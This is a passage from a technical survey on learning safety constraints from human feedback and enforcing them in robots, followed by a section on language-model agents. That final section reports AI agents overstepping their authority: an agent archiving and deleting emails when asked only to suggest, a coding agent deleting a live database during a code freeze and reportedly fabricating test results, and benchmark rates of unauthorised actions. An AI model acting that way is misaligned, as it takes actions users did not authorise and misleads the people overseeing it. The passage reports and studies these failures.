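To use the learned costs, a designer chooses the share of runs that should be acceptable, such as d = 0.9. Low and colleagues then require the average total cost of a run to be at most −log d, or about 0.105, which is stricter than requiring the expected share of acceptable runs to be at least d. Suppose the model is certain that 95% of runs are acceptable and gives each of the others a 1% chance of being acceptable. The expected share is just over 95%, above the 90% target. But the average cost is 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.23, more than twice the limit, so the robot must be more cautious than the designer asked.

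### How well TraCeS assigned blame

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, such as running under a speed limit or circling an area without leaving it. The simulator kept a hidden count of costs and labelled a run as a violation once the count passed 25. TraCeS had no access to the costs or the limit, yet its average cost after training was below 25 in all 12 tasks. The costs it inferred also tended to peak around the step where the hidden count passed 25.

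A simpler method that learned a cost function and a limit separately stayed below 25 in only five tasks. The cost function and limit it learns are also ambiguous, because adding the same amount to the limit and to the total cost of every run doesn't change the method's predictions.

The tables report average costs but not the share of runs that stayed within the limit, which d is supposed to control. In one task the average was 24.1, so many individual runs could have exceeded 25.

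The TraCeS experiments also used more than one label per run. In the speed-limit tasks, the simulator stopped every 20 steps to label the whole run up to that point, which makes 50 labels for a run of 1,000 steps. If a run was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the model only had to estimate how much each of the 20 steps in between contributed to the change. TraCeS used between about 2,700 and 5,700 of these labelled runs per task, in addition to the data that prepared the model before training began. A person could supply the same information with less effort by noting when a run first went wrong.

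When Low and colleagues gave each of 5,000 runs only one label, at the end, the average cost exceeded the limit in two of four tasks and reached 50.8 in one of them.

The paper describes the method as robust to moderate labelling errors, but its robustness depended on the task. With 1,000 labelled runs and 5% of the labels wrong, the average cost stayed within the limit on three of four tasks. On the fourth, which used a one-legged hopping robot, it rose from 18.0 to 33.9. With 20% of the labels wrong, it exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

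Only one small test used a human judge. A simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" had to stay upright for 150 steps, and a person labelled 100 runs for each of three repetitions. The agent trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 66.7% of its test runs, compared with 33.3% for the simpler method.

### When every state in a bad run gets the blame

*Safety through feedback in constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses a cruder method, RLSF, to decide which states in a segment are unsafe. RLSF labels every state in a rejected segment unsafe and every state in an accepted segment safe, then trains a classifier on these noisy labels. A harmless state that appears mostly in rejected segments will end up in the unsafe set, and longer segments cause more harmless states to be mislabeled. RLSF also requires the true limit in advance. It collects feedback mainly on runs unlike earlier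 ones, which reduces the number of labels needed.

Low and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tasks. These three show how the results varied:

| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost (limit 25) | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car circling an area | TraCeS | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
| | RLSF | 14.3 | 33.8 | 7,479 |
| Four-legged "ant" with a speed limit | TraCeS | 2,885 | 19.5 | 4,657 |
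| | RLSF | 2,221 | 5.8 | 9,036 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | TraCeS | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |
| | RLSF | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 |

RLSF stayed within the limit in seven of the eight tasks, usually by a wide margin. It was both faster and safer than TraCeS on the walker task, although it used almost three times as many labelled runs. It needed fewer labelled runs than TraCeS on two other tasks. In the human test, its agent stayed upright in 50.0% of runs. Knowing the limit is an advantage in these comparisons, but a household user is unlikely to be able to supply one.

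### Comparing two runs

A person may find it easier to say which of two runs was safer than to judge either one alone. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If Ĉ(τ) is the predicted total cost of a run τ, then

P(the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁))

A larger gap in cost makes the preference more certain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) treat a safe or unsafe label as the same kind of comparison. They compare the labelled run with an imagined run that is exactly at the limit of what is acceptable and has a predicted cost of 0. The probability that a run is safe is then σ(−Ĉ(τ)), and a policy satisfies the learned constraint if its average predicted cost is at most 0.

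The model learns the order of the runs well, but the average also depends on how far apart their costs are. Take five runs with true costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 70 and a limit of 20. The average is 22, so the policy is unsafe. Suppose the model scores the four safe runs −1 each and the unsafe run 3.5. It has ranked and classified every run correctly, but the average score is −0.1, so the robot concludes that its policy is safe.

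Further training does little to correct this, because the loss hardly changes once a run's score is clearly on the correct side of 0. At a score of 3.5, the unsafe run adds only 0.03 to the loss. Li and colleagues argue that large, rare costs are typical of safety problems because accidents come in clusters. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is probably surrounded by others.

Their remedy is a dead zone of width δ above the limit. The loss for an unsafe run changes from −log σ(Ĉ) to −log σ(Ĉ − δ), so the model has to raise the run's score above δ instead of just above 0. With δ at 1, the unsafe run in the example adds 0.08 to the loss instead of 0.03, and the upward pressure on its score is about 2.6 times as strong. If the score rises to 4.5, the average becomes 0.1, which correctly identifies the policy as unsafe.

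Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the scores of unsafe runs compared with the ordinary loss. They don't prove that the new scores match the true costs, and the method has no direct information about how bad each accident was. The right width therefore depends on the problem. During training, they adjust the width, δ, to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the share in the latest labels. The printed rule uses gradient descent, but the predicted share is calculated by counting runs, so it does not change smoothly with δ. Anyone implementing the method needs a substitute, such as widening the dead zone whenever the model predicts too few violations.

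Another term in the loss rewards the model for assigning different costs to different runs, since nearly identical costs would give the robot little to learn from. This term needs a small weight. In one test, making the weight ten times larger reduced the final return from 23.4 to 6.5.

### Accurate labels, unsafe policies

The main experiments covered six simulated tasks. In one of them, a robot had to reach a series of targets without hitting obstacles:

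| Method | Return | Average cost (limit 20) | Accuracy of safe and unsafe predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs known | 23.5 | 20.7 | |
| Dead zone | 23.4 | 18.5 | 87% |
| Ordinary preference model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 85% |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | 83% |

The three learned models classified runs about equally well but led to very different behaviour. In the hardest task, where the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the ordinary model was 82% accurate and the model with a dead zone was 80% accurate. But the ordinary model's policy had an average cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40, while the dead-zone model's policy averaged 37.5. The ordinary model's policies exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, and the dead-zone model's policies in none.

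RLSF failed in the opposite direction, by overestimating cost. In the target task, its predicted cost averaged 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, so the robot gave up most of its return to avoid nonexistent harm. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to feedback on long segments. That would help explain why RLSF did better in the tests by Low and colleagues, where it received a label every 20 steps.

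A simulator generated all the labels for these control tasks, with a budget of 20,000 queries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without errors or inconsistencies. In an appendix, they measure how far the predicted costs are from the true ones when some comparisons are wrong. In the target task, this distance grew from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10% errors and 82.8 with 30%. The ordinary model's distance was 42.7 with clean labels and 79.6 with 30% errors, so the dead zone no longer had an advantage at that error rate. The test doesn't show how safely a robot would behave with models trained on the noisier labels.

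### Comparisons from people with different goals

Comparisons from several people raise a further problem, because the people may want different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. They prove that with unlimited data, a single learned model scores every safe run above every unsafe one if

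K > 2L × (the largest personal reward or penalty for one step)

where L is the number of steps in a run. For a 15-step route with personal rewards of at most 1 per step, K has to be more than 30. One unsafe step must therefore outweigh anything a person could gain over the whole route. That may be true of a broken heirloom, but it is unlikely to be true of a dirty carpet.

Even when the condition holds, the model also learns the personal preferences of whoever answers most often. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking becomes identical to that group's. With ten possible runs, a share above 90% is always enough. They also trained a model on data in which a majority contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. It still scored safe runs above unsafe ones but gave too much reward to runs that suited the majority.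 If this model were added to a robot's reward for a new task, the robot would be rewarded for serving the majority's goals as well as for following the safety rules everyone shares.

### Giving a reason

Asking users for a reason seems like a natural way to clarify ambiguous labels. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user watches two short clips of a racing car and says whether each is safe. If only one is safe, the system records a preference for that clip. If both are safe, the user picks the one they like better, for example because the car covers more of the track.

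The system turns each answer into a number μ. With the weights that Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, μ is 1 if the first clip is preferable for safety and 0.75 if it is preferable for any other reason. The corresponding values for the second clip are 0 and 0.25. Training uses the same preference model as before, with rewards in place of costs, and minimises

−[ μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P) ]

where P is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first clip. For a single comparison, this loss is lowest when P equals μ. An ordinary preference with μ at 0.75 therefore asks for a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, between the total rewards of the two clips. A safety preference with μ at 1 always pushes for a larger gap.

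If both clips are unsafe, μ is 0.5, so the model learns nothing about which was worse. A longer version of the method addresses mixed cases by ranking the reasons. For example, hitting another car ranks above driving over a pothole, which ranks above driving on grass. The user names only the most serious reason that applies, and its weight sets μ.

The reason affects only this weight. If breaking a vase and dirtying a carpet had the same weight, "because of the vase" and "because of the carpet" would produce identical training data, and the model would still have to infer from the images what went wrong. A feature mark links the objection directly to the vase.

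Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that models trained this way put safety first. The proof shows that safety preferences influence the model more while its predictions are uncertain, but it doesn't guarantee that safety comes first. The car adds up predicted rewards over its whole planned route, so enough small gains from driving faster could still outweigh one unsafe step.

The feedback came from real users because a simulated user would have needed the true reward for each clip. No such reward existed, since the clips came from a learned imitation of the racing game. In the experiments, safety reasons could make the car significantly safer or make it prioritize the kind of safety a user cared about most, sometimes at the expense of performance or other kinds of safety.

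### Labelling things that never happened

The two states needed to answer the question about the vase and the carpet may never occur in an ordinary run, and producing one of them on purpose would mean breaking a vase. The system can instead show the user imagined states. It first uses recordings of earlier runs to learn a world model, which predicts what the robot would see after each action. It then uses that model to generate situations for the user to judge.

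*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReQueST, a method that searches for imagined runs on which a person's feedback would be most informative, collects that feedback, retrains its reward model and searches again. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applied ReQueST to a first-person task in which an agent collects objects. All the data came from human contractors, and the agent showed roughly a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

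Kazantzidis and colleagues criticise ReQueST because the repeated searches take a lot of computation and keep the user in a long feedback loop. In their method, the user plays the racing game inside the world model for a few minutes and deliberately drives into unsafe situations. The system cuts these imagined drives into clips and asks the user for all the comparisons at once. This saved significant computation, although training the world model for the harder version of the game still took 42 hours on a computing cluster.

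The world model can simulate accidents realistically only if its training recordings contain something similar. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore recommend including past failures or staging mild ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. But the substitutes must behave enough like the real thing. A model trained only on recordings of falling plastic cups may predict that a porcelain cup will survive a drop, and the user would then label the drop safe. For accidents too dangerous to stage, such as a car going over a cliff, they suggest treating the states near the edge as unsafe.

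## Enforcing a constraint learned from people

A learned unsafe set has no effect until the robot's choice of actions depends on it. Designers can arrange this in four main ways, and each leaves some way for the robot to do what the person objected to:

| Method | What the designer sets | When the robot can still enter an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The cost of an unsafe state | When the gain is larger than the expected penalty |
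| Constrained MDP | A budget for average cost | As often as the budget allows |
| Action removal | The predicted risk at which an action becomes unavailable | When the prediction is too low or no safe action is left |
| Safety filter | The point at which a backup controller takes over | When the filter mispredicts what will happen |

### When a penalty works like a constraint

Suppose the user of the switch robot has locked door 2. The robot can cross the carpet, for a total of −6, or take the long way round, for −15. Crossing scores 9 points higher, so the robot will still cross if the penalty for doing so is below 9.

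If crossing dirties the carpet only one time in ten, the robot expects to pay only a tenth of the penalty P. It compares −6 − 0.1P with −15, so P now has to exceed 90. In general, a penalty deters the robot if

P > (task reward gained) / (increase in the probability of harm)

The smaller the probability, the larger the penalty has to be, so no single penalty works for every risk. A penalty of 100 stops the robot from taking a 10% risk to save nine points, but not an 8% risk.

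Uncertainty in a classifier has the same effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), the agent's reward falls by a fixed factor times the predicted probability of reaching an unsafe state. If a classifier gives a dirty carpet only a 10% chance of being unsafe, the factor must again exceed 90 to deter the agent from crossing, even if crossing always leaves dirt.

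The penalty needed also depends on the robot's other routes. If the user frees door 2 and box 1, the robot has a route worth −8, and a penalty just above 2 keeps it off the carpet. If door 2 stays locked and an obstruction lengthens the long way round to 30 steps, a penalty of 10 is no longer enough.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a formula for a sufficient penalty:

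penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest average time to finish among policies that eventually finish. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. It is 1 when nothing happens by chance and shrinks as chance matters more, which matches the division by one tenth in the carpet example.

In the simplest case, an agent is one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal. It loses one point per step, and reaching either state ends the task. If the penalty for reaching the unsafe state is 1, the agent does best to go there deliberately, because that ends the task sooner. It heads for the goal only if the penalty is above 2, the threshold given by the formula.

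Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the formula as an exact threshold for any task reward, but the penalty it gives is often larger than necessary. If the goal were closer than the hazard, a tiny penalty would be enough. Their definition of controllability also needs to exclude pairs of equally safe policies. Otherwise, controllability would be zero in any room with two safe routes, and the penalty would be infinite.

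Setting an enormous penalty to be safe can also slow learning, as it did in their grid world with lava. Their practical algorithm therefore estimates the penalty during training from the best and worst values the agent has seen so far.

### A budget for average cost

A constrained MDP replaces the penalty with a budget. Each state and action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The cost could be 1 whenever the robot enters the learned unsafe set, for example. With C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy and d for the budget, the problem is to

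maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Saisubramanian and colleagues' slack works the other way round, by limiting the loss of task reward and minimising the side effects.

A common way to solve a constrained MDP uses the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ [C(π) − d]

The number λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. While λ stays fixed, the robot faces an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

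λ ← max(0, λ + η [C(π) − d])

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. Designers therefore don't have to guess the penalty, because the algorithm searches for it.

In the earlier example of the carpet route and the long way round, suppose a dirty carpet has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, the step size is 1 and the multiplier λ is updated once per trip. λ starts at 0, so the robot crosses the carpet. Each crossing is 0.9 over budget, which raises λ by 0.9. After ten trips λ reaches 9, and the robot switches to the long way round. λ then falls by 0.1 per trip until it drops below 9, when the robot crosses once more and λ rises again. From then on, the robot dirties the carpet on about one trip in ten, which is the rate the budget permits.

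The constraint limits an average, so it doesn't rule out any single violation. A budget of one broken plate per ten trips allows a robot to break one plate every tenth trip or ten at once every hundredth. The robot also dirtied the carpet on all of its first ten trips, because the multiplier rises only in response to violations.

In principle, a budget of zero is a hard constraint, because if costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the robot never incurs one. But training may not find such a policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the budget to zero for the constrained methods in their tests and still report frequent violations.

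Budgets can nevertheless be much easier to write than weights. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) used only constraints, with no reward, to train a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up. For example, the robot's body must not touch the floor, and its legs must not swing too fast. The robot reached the target pose in simulation, while policies trained with five hand-written reward functions did not. The trained policy also worked on the real robot without further training.

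Two details in the paper could mislead someone copying the method. The paper prints a maximum over λ, but its algorithm correctly changes λ in the direction that lowers L. The paper also describes a limit on the "probability of an event during an episode", but this limit applies to the share of time steps at which the event occurs, so a 5% limit would allow a robot to touch the floor for a few steps in every run.

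### Why banning unsafe states can come too late

A robot can enforce a learned constraint by removing the actions that violate it, so that it never weighs those actions against reward. If the robot has an exact model, it can do this with the linear program described earlier. If its model is learned, it can predict where each action leads and discard those that end in the learned unsafe set.

This is enough for a slow robot, but not for one with momentum. Suppose a robot is three squares from a vase, moving towards it at three squares per step, and can change its speed by only one square per step at each step. The robot brakes to two squares per step, which leaves it one square from the vase. It then brakes to one square per step and hits the vase. At that last step, every available action would have broken the vase. If the robot had started four squares away, it could have stopped with one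 square to spare.

A user who labels only broken vases as unsafe has not labeled the earlier states that lead to a break. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not marked as a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer brake in time.

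Discounting makes these states look better than they are, because the accident comes later. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty has to be to compensate. If an accident follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable, and the agent then receives a penalty P at every step forever, safe actions are always preferable when

P > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards for one step. With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ at 0.95, P must exceed 1.67 if H is 10 and 13 if H is 50. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes.

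A person can also apply the label earlier. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), someone watches simulated runs and stops any that look unsafe, which can be as soon as a collision seems imminent. The system can also move each label back by a few steps. Both ways of labeling earlier depend on how well people judge braking distances.

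### Computing where failure becomes unavoidable

The robot can instead work out the irrecoverable states for itself. Let ℓ(s) be 1 if the classifier considers state s safe and −1 if it considers it a failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, defines a second value V(s), which is unrelated to the task value V(π):

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the worst label the robot will encounter from s onwards if it does everything it can to stay safe. The failure set contains the states with ℓ(s) below 0, and the unavoidable-failure set contains all the states with V(s) below 0.

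The algorithm computes V by setting it equal to ℓ everywhere and then applying the equation repeatedly. In the vase example, V is negative at first only in states with a broken vase. The first pass adds the state with one square left at speed 2 to the negative states, because every action from there breaks the vase. The next pass adds the state with three squares left at speed 3. The algorithm stops when a pass adds no more states.

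*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to robots that see through cameras. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a world model predicts the next latent state after each action. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns ℓ from those labels. A neural network then learns V from runs imagined by the world model, so training it doesn't require the robot to cause more accidents.

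The result is a safety filter. When a controller proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V at that state is above a margin ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the safest action according to a separate safety policy. The filter works with any controller, including a person with a joystick.

To make the learning stable, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version of the equation:

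V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Discounting can also make a filter miss unavoidable failures that are many steps away. With labels of 1 and −1, a state in which failure is unavoidable but still k steps away gets a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. If γ is 0.95, this value is positive from 14 steps onwards, so a filter with no margin would let the robot enter such a state. A margin of 0.3, which Nakamura and colleagues used on their real robot, would catch failures up to 20 steps away. They chose a positive margin to allow for numerical errors and delays, but it also offsets the effect of discounting.

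### Tests on blocks and sweets

In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

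Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. They also tested SQRL, a method that estimates the risk of each action and rejects those above a limit. Both SQRL and the latent filter supervised the penalty-trained policy. Each row covers 50 attempts:

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
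| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled blocks in 10 attempts with the filter, slightly fewer than the 14 with SQRL. Halving SQRL's risk limit reduced its failures to 11 but left most attempts unfinished. The filter's clearer advantage is that it prevented failures without stopping the robot from working.

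In the hardware test, a Franka robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful pickups and 150 of spills. The researchers labelled the visible failures by hand.

They deliberately trained a bad policy by demonstrating unsafe grasps on a sealed bag. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

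The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the world model mispredicted how they would move. They say their implementation has no formal safety guarantee.

The filter also has to learn V again whenever the user adds a constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user specify a constraint while the robot is running, by providing an image of a state to avoid. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image's latent state exceeds a calibrated threshold.

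### When the world model is wrong

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also treats unfamiliar states as failures, to catch accidents missing from the world model's recordings. It uses disagreement among several prediction models as the sign that a state is unfamiliar.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that this sign can be absent even when the world model is wrong. In its simulation, a car travels 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as its world model predicts. The prediction models had all been trained on data that excluded the slippery area, and their predictions still agreed there. The car crashed both with this filter and with the original latent filter.

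Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the car observes one step later. It calculates a radius from recent errors and uses the lowest V within that radius of the next predicted state. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, the radius expanded and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures on hardware than with existing latent filters.

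The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the car crashes. The bound is also loose for short runs. With a target of 10%, a further tolerance of 10% for the calibration runs and a step size of 0.05, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 39% of steps in a 100-step run. The theorem also assumes that a new run resembles the calibration runs, and an unexpectedly slippery floor could break that assumption.

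### How classifier errors change behaviour

A classifier can fail even if the world model is perfect. Suppose the user has freed door 2 and locked the carpet and the boxes. The best permitted route goes through the door and is worth −11. If the classifier wrongly flags the open door, the robot takes the long way round and loses four points. If it wrongly passes a dirty carpet, a route worth −6 becomes available and the robot always takes it.

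The classifier's misses therefore matter even when they are rare. A robot choosing at random would rarely come across one, but a planner searches for the best route that the classifier allows, and unsafe shortcuts are often fast. Suppose there are 50 unsafe shortcuts, all faster than the safe route, and the classifier has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one, which is enough for the planner to choose an unsafe route, is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

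Making the classifier more cautious reduces misses but increases false alarms. Conformal calibration uses examples to set the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen level ε, however poor the classifier is. Unlike the earlier rule for choosing a threshold, it doesn't need accurate probabilities.

Feldman and colleagues do this with very few labels:

1. A person watches the robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at which each of these N runs stopped.
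2. For every stored state, it calculates the distance to the nearest other stored state.
3. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and takes number k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
4. From then on, it flags any state within this distance of a stored one.

With 25 stopped runs and ε at 0.1, k is 24. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the other 25, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 26, so the system has at least a 24/26 chance, or about 92%, of flagging it. With 25 examples, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, so stricter limits require more labels. Feldman and colleagues also subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which keeps the same guarantee with fewer false alarms.

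If two people disagree about what is unsafe, the system can keep a separate region for each person and flag any state that falls in either region.

### What a calibrated threshold costs

A filter can meet a guarantee on missed hazards and still refuse many safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested how many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a maze with a randomly placed block, and an action is hazardous if the ball hits the block or a wall. One filter used the world model's latent states, and another used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, which came from the simulator.

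| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused with the world model's latent states | Safe actions refused with the separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

The world model's encoder had discarded information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter based on the world model did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the other filter did in 86% of pairs.

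They also grouped similar states and actions into cells and measured what share of safe actions fell in the same cell as a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all of these safe actions to avoid every recorded hazard. The share was about 96% with the world model's latent states and 45% with the separate encoder.

At the 2% setting, a planner supervised by the first filter reached 39% of the goals it could have reached. With the second filter, it reached 72%, the same as with no filter, and hit a wall in 6% of runs, down from 37%.

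### Where the guarantee stops

The first filter also met its 2% limit while accepting 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The limit applies to hazards as a whole, and most of them involved walls, which that filter could handle. A user who cares mainly about the block would need to calibrate on block hazards separately.

The 2% also applies to each hazardous action separately. About 17% of actions in the recorded data were hazardous. If a robot proposed hazardous actions at that rate and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss in 60 actions would be about 18%. Feldman and colleagues avoid this accumulation by calibrating on the state at which each run first becomes unsafe, so their limit covers the whole run.

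Every such guarantee assumes that future hazards resemble the calibration examples. Feldman and colleagues calculate how much protection is lost when they don't, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. With 25 examples and a distance of 0.1, a 10% miss rate can rise to about 28%. (The printed inequality points the wrong way, since the result should be a lower limit on how many unsafe states the system flags.)

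Avoiding the flagged region changes the agent's conditions. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that didn't know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of flights without a safeguard. They calibrated a region with ε at 0.1 and made the drone plan around it. The drone still crashed in 32% of flights when the region was off limits and in 30% when entering it carried a penalty. The crashes moved to the corners of obstacles, which the region didn't cover. Using a learned risk estimate with a recovery policy instead reduced the crash rate only to 50%.

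Their own method lowered the figure to 14%. The drone follows its original plan until the plan enters the flagged region, then steers towards the nearest recorded flight that stayed safe. Because the drone behaves as it did during calibration until the first alert, the limit on missed warnings still applies. That limit allows unwarned crashes in up to 5.2% of flights (0.1 × 52%). It doesn't cover crashes after a warning, when the drone may be too close to an obstacle or have no safe flight nearby to follow. In a larger simulation with 500 flights per setting, the total crash rate was close to the limit for unwarned crashes. Feldman and colleagues also used feedback from people watching simulated video to modify a real drone's controller, and report that it flew more safely in 30 test flights across six navigation tasks.

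## Off-limits marks for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests with a name and arguments, such as send_email(to=alice, body=…). The model writes each request, and other software checks it before carrying it out if designed to do so. These requests are easier to inspect than the actions of a robot, which needs cameras and a learned model to tell that it is about to hit a vase.

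The features of such an agent's surroundings include files, database records, sent messages and account balances. People mark them in ways that resemble the marks in the switch room:

| Mark | Closest equivalent in the switch room |
|---|---|
| The agent may read a folder but not change it | The carpet is locked |
| Nobody may change the production database, the live one that customers use | Every feature in one part of the building is locked |
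| The agent may visit only the sites on a list | The robot may enter only certain rooms |
| A payment needs approval | The robot has to ask before it moves box 1 |

Many of these marks apply to actions rather than features. A lock on the carpet rules out every way of dirtying it, but a rule about a delete tool does not cover another tool that overwrites the same file. To protect the file, a developer has to restrict access where it is stored or write a rule for every tool that can change it.

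A mark can take effect in the prompt, in a check on each tool call, or inside the model.

### Limits given only in words

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user called Emily who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. With no other safeguard, the request goes through these steps:

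1. The software gives the model Emily's request and a description of the available tools, including those for archiving and deleting.
2. The model writes a call to read the inbox, and the software returns the messages.
3. The model writes its list of suggestions, a call to archive or delete something, or both.
4. The software carries out any call the model has written.

In the example, the agent returns the list but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Emily loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

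The word "suggest" was her only mark, and the agent had to infer from it that deleting was off limits. If she had asked it to "sort out" her inbox, the agent wouldn't have had even that hint. "Don't archive or delete anything" would be much clearer, but the software would still carry out a delete call in step 4 if the agent made one.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using an AI coding agent from Replit. He said that it deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) reported that the database was live and that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system.

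The agent later called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". This statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is true. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent reportedly also fabricated test results. Whatever the cause, the agent had enough access to delete the data, so the freeze depended on the agent following the instruction.

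### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this kind of failure. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The agent can take those actions in the test environment, but it can always finish the task without them. It can also consult a simulated user, who refuses anything outside the instruction.

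GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took an action on the unauthorised list. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. Another language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorisation.

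More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings did (17.6%).

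Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the whole difference. Real users, who often approve prompts without reading them, may also be a weaker safeguard than the simulated user.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested agents on tasks that derive from known failures and include pressures to overstep, so they go too far when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. But the test counts only the actions on each task's list, so it could miss other kinds of overstepping.

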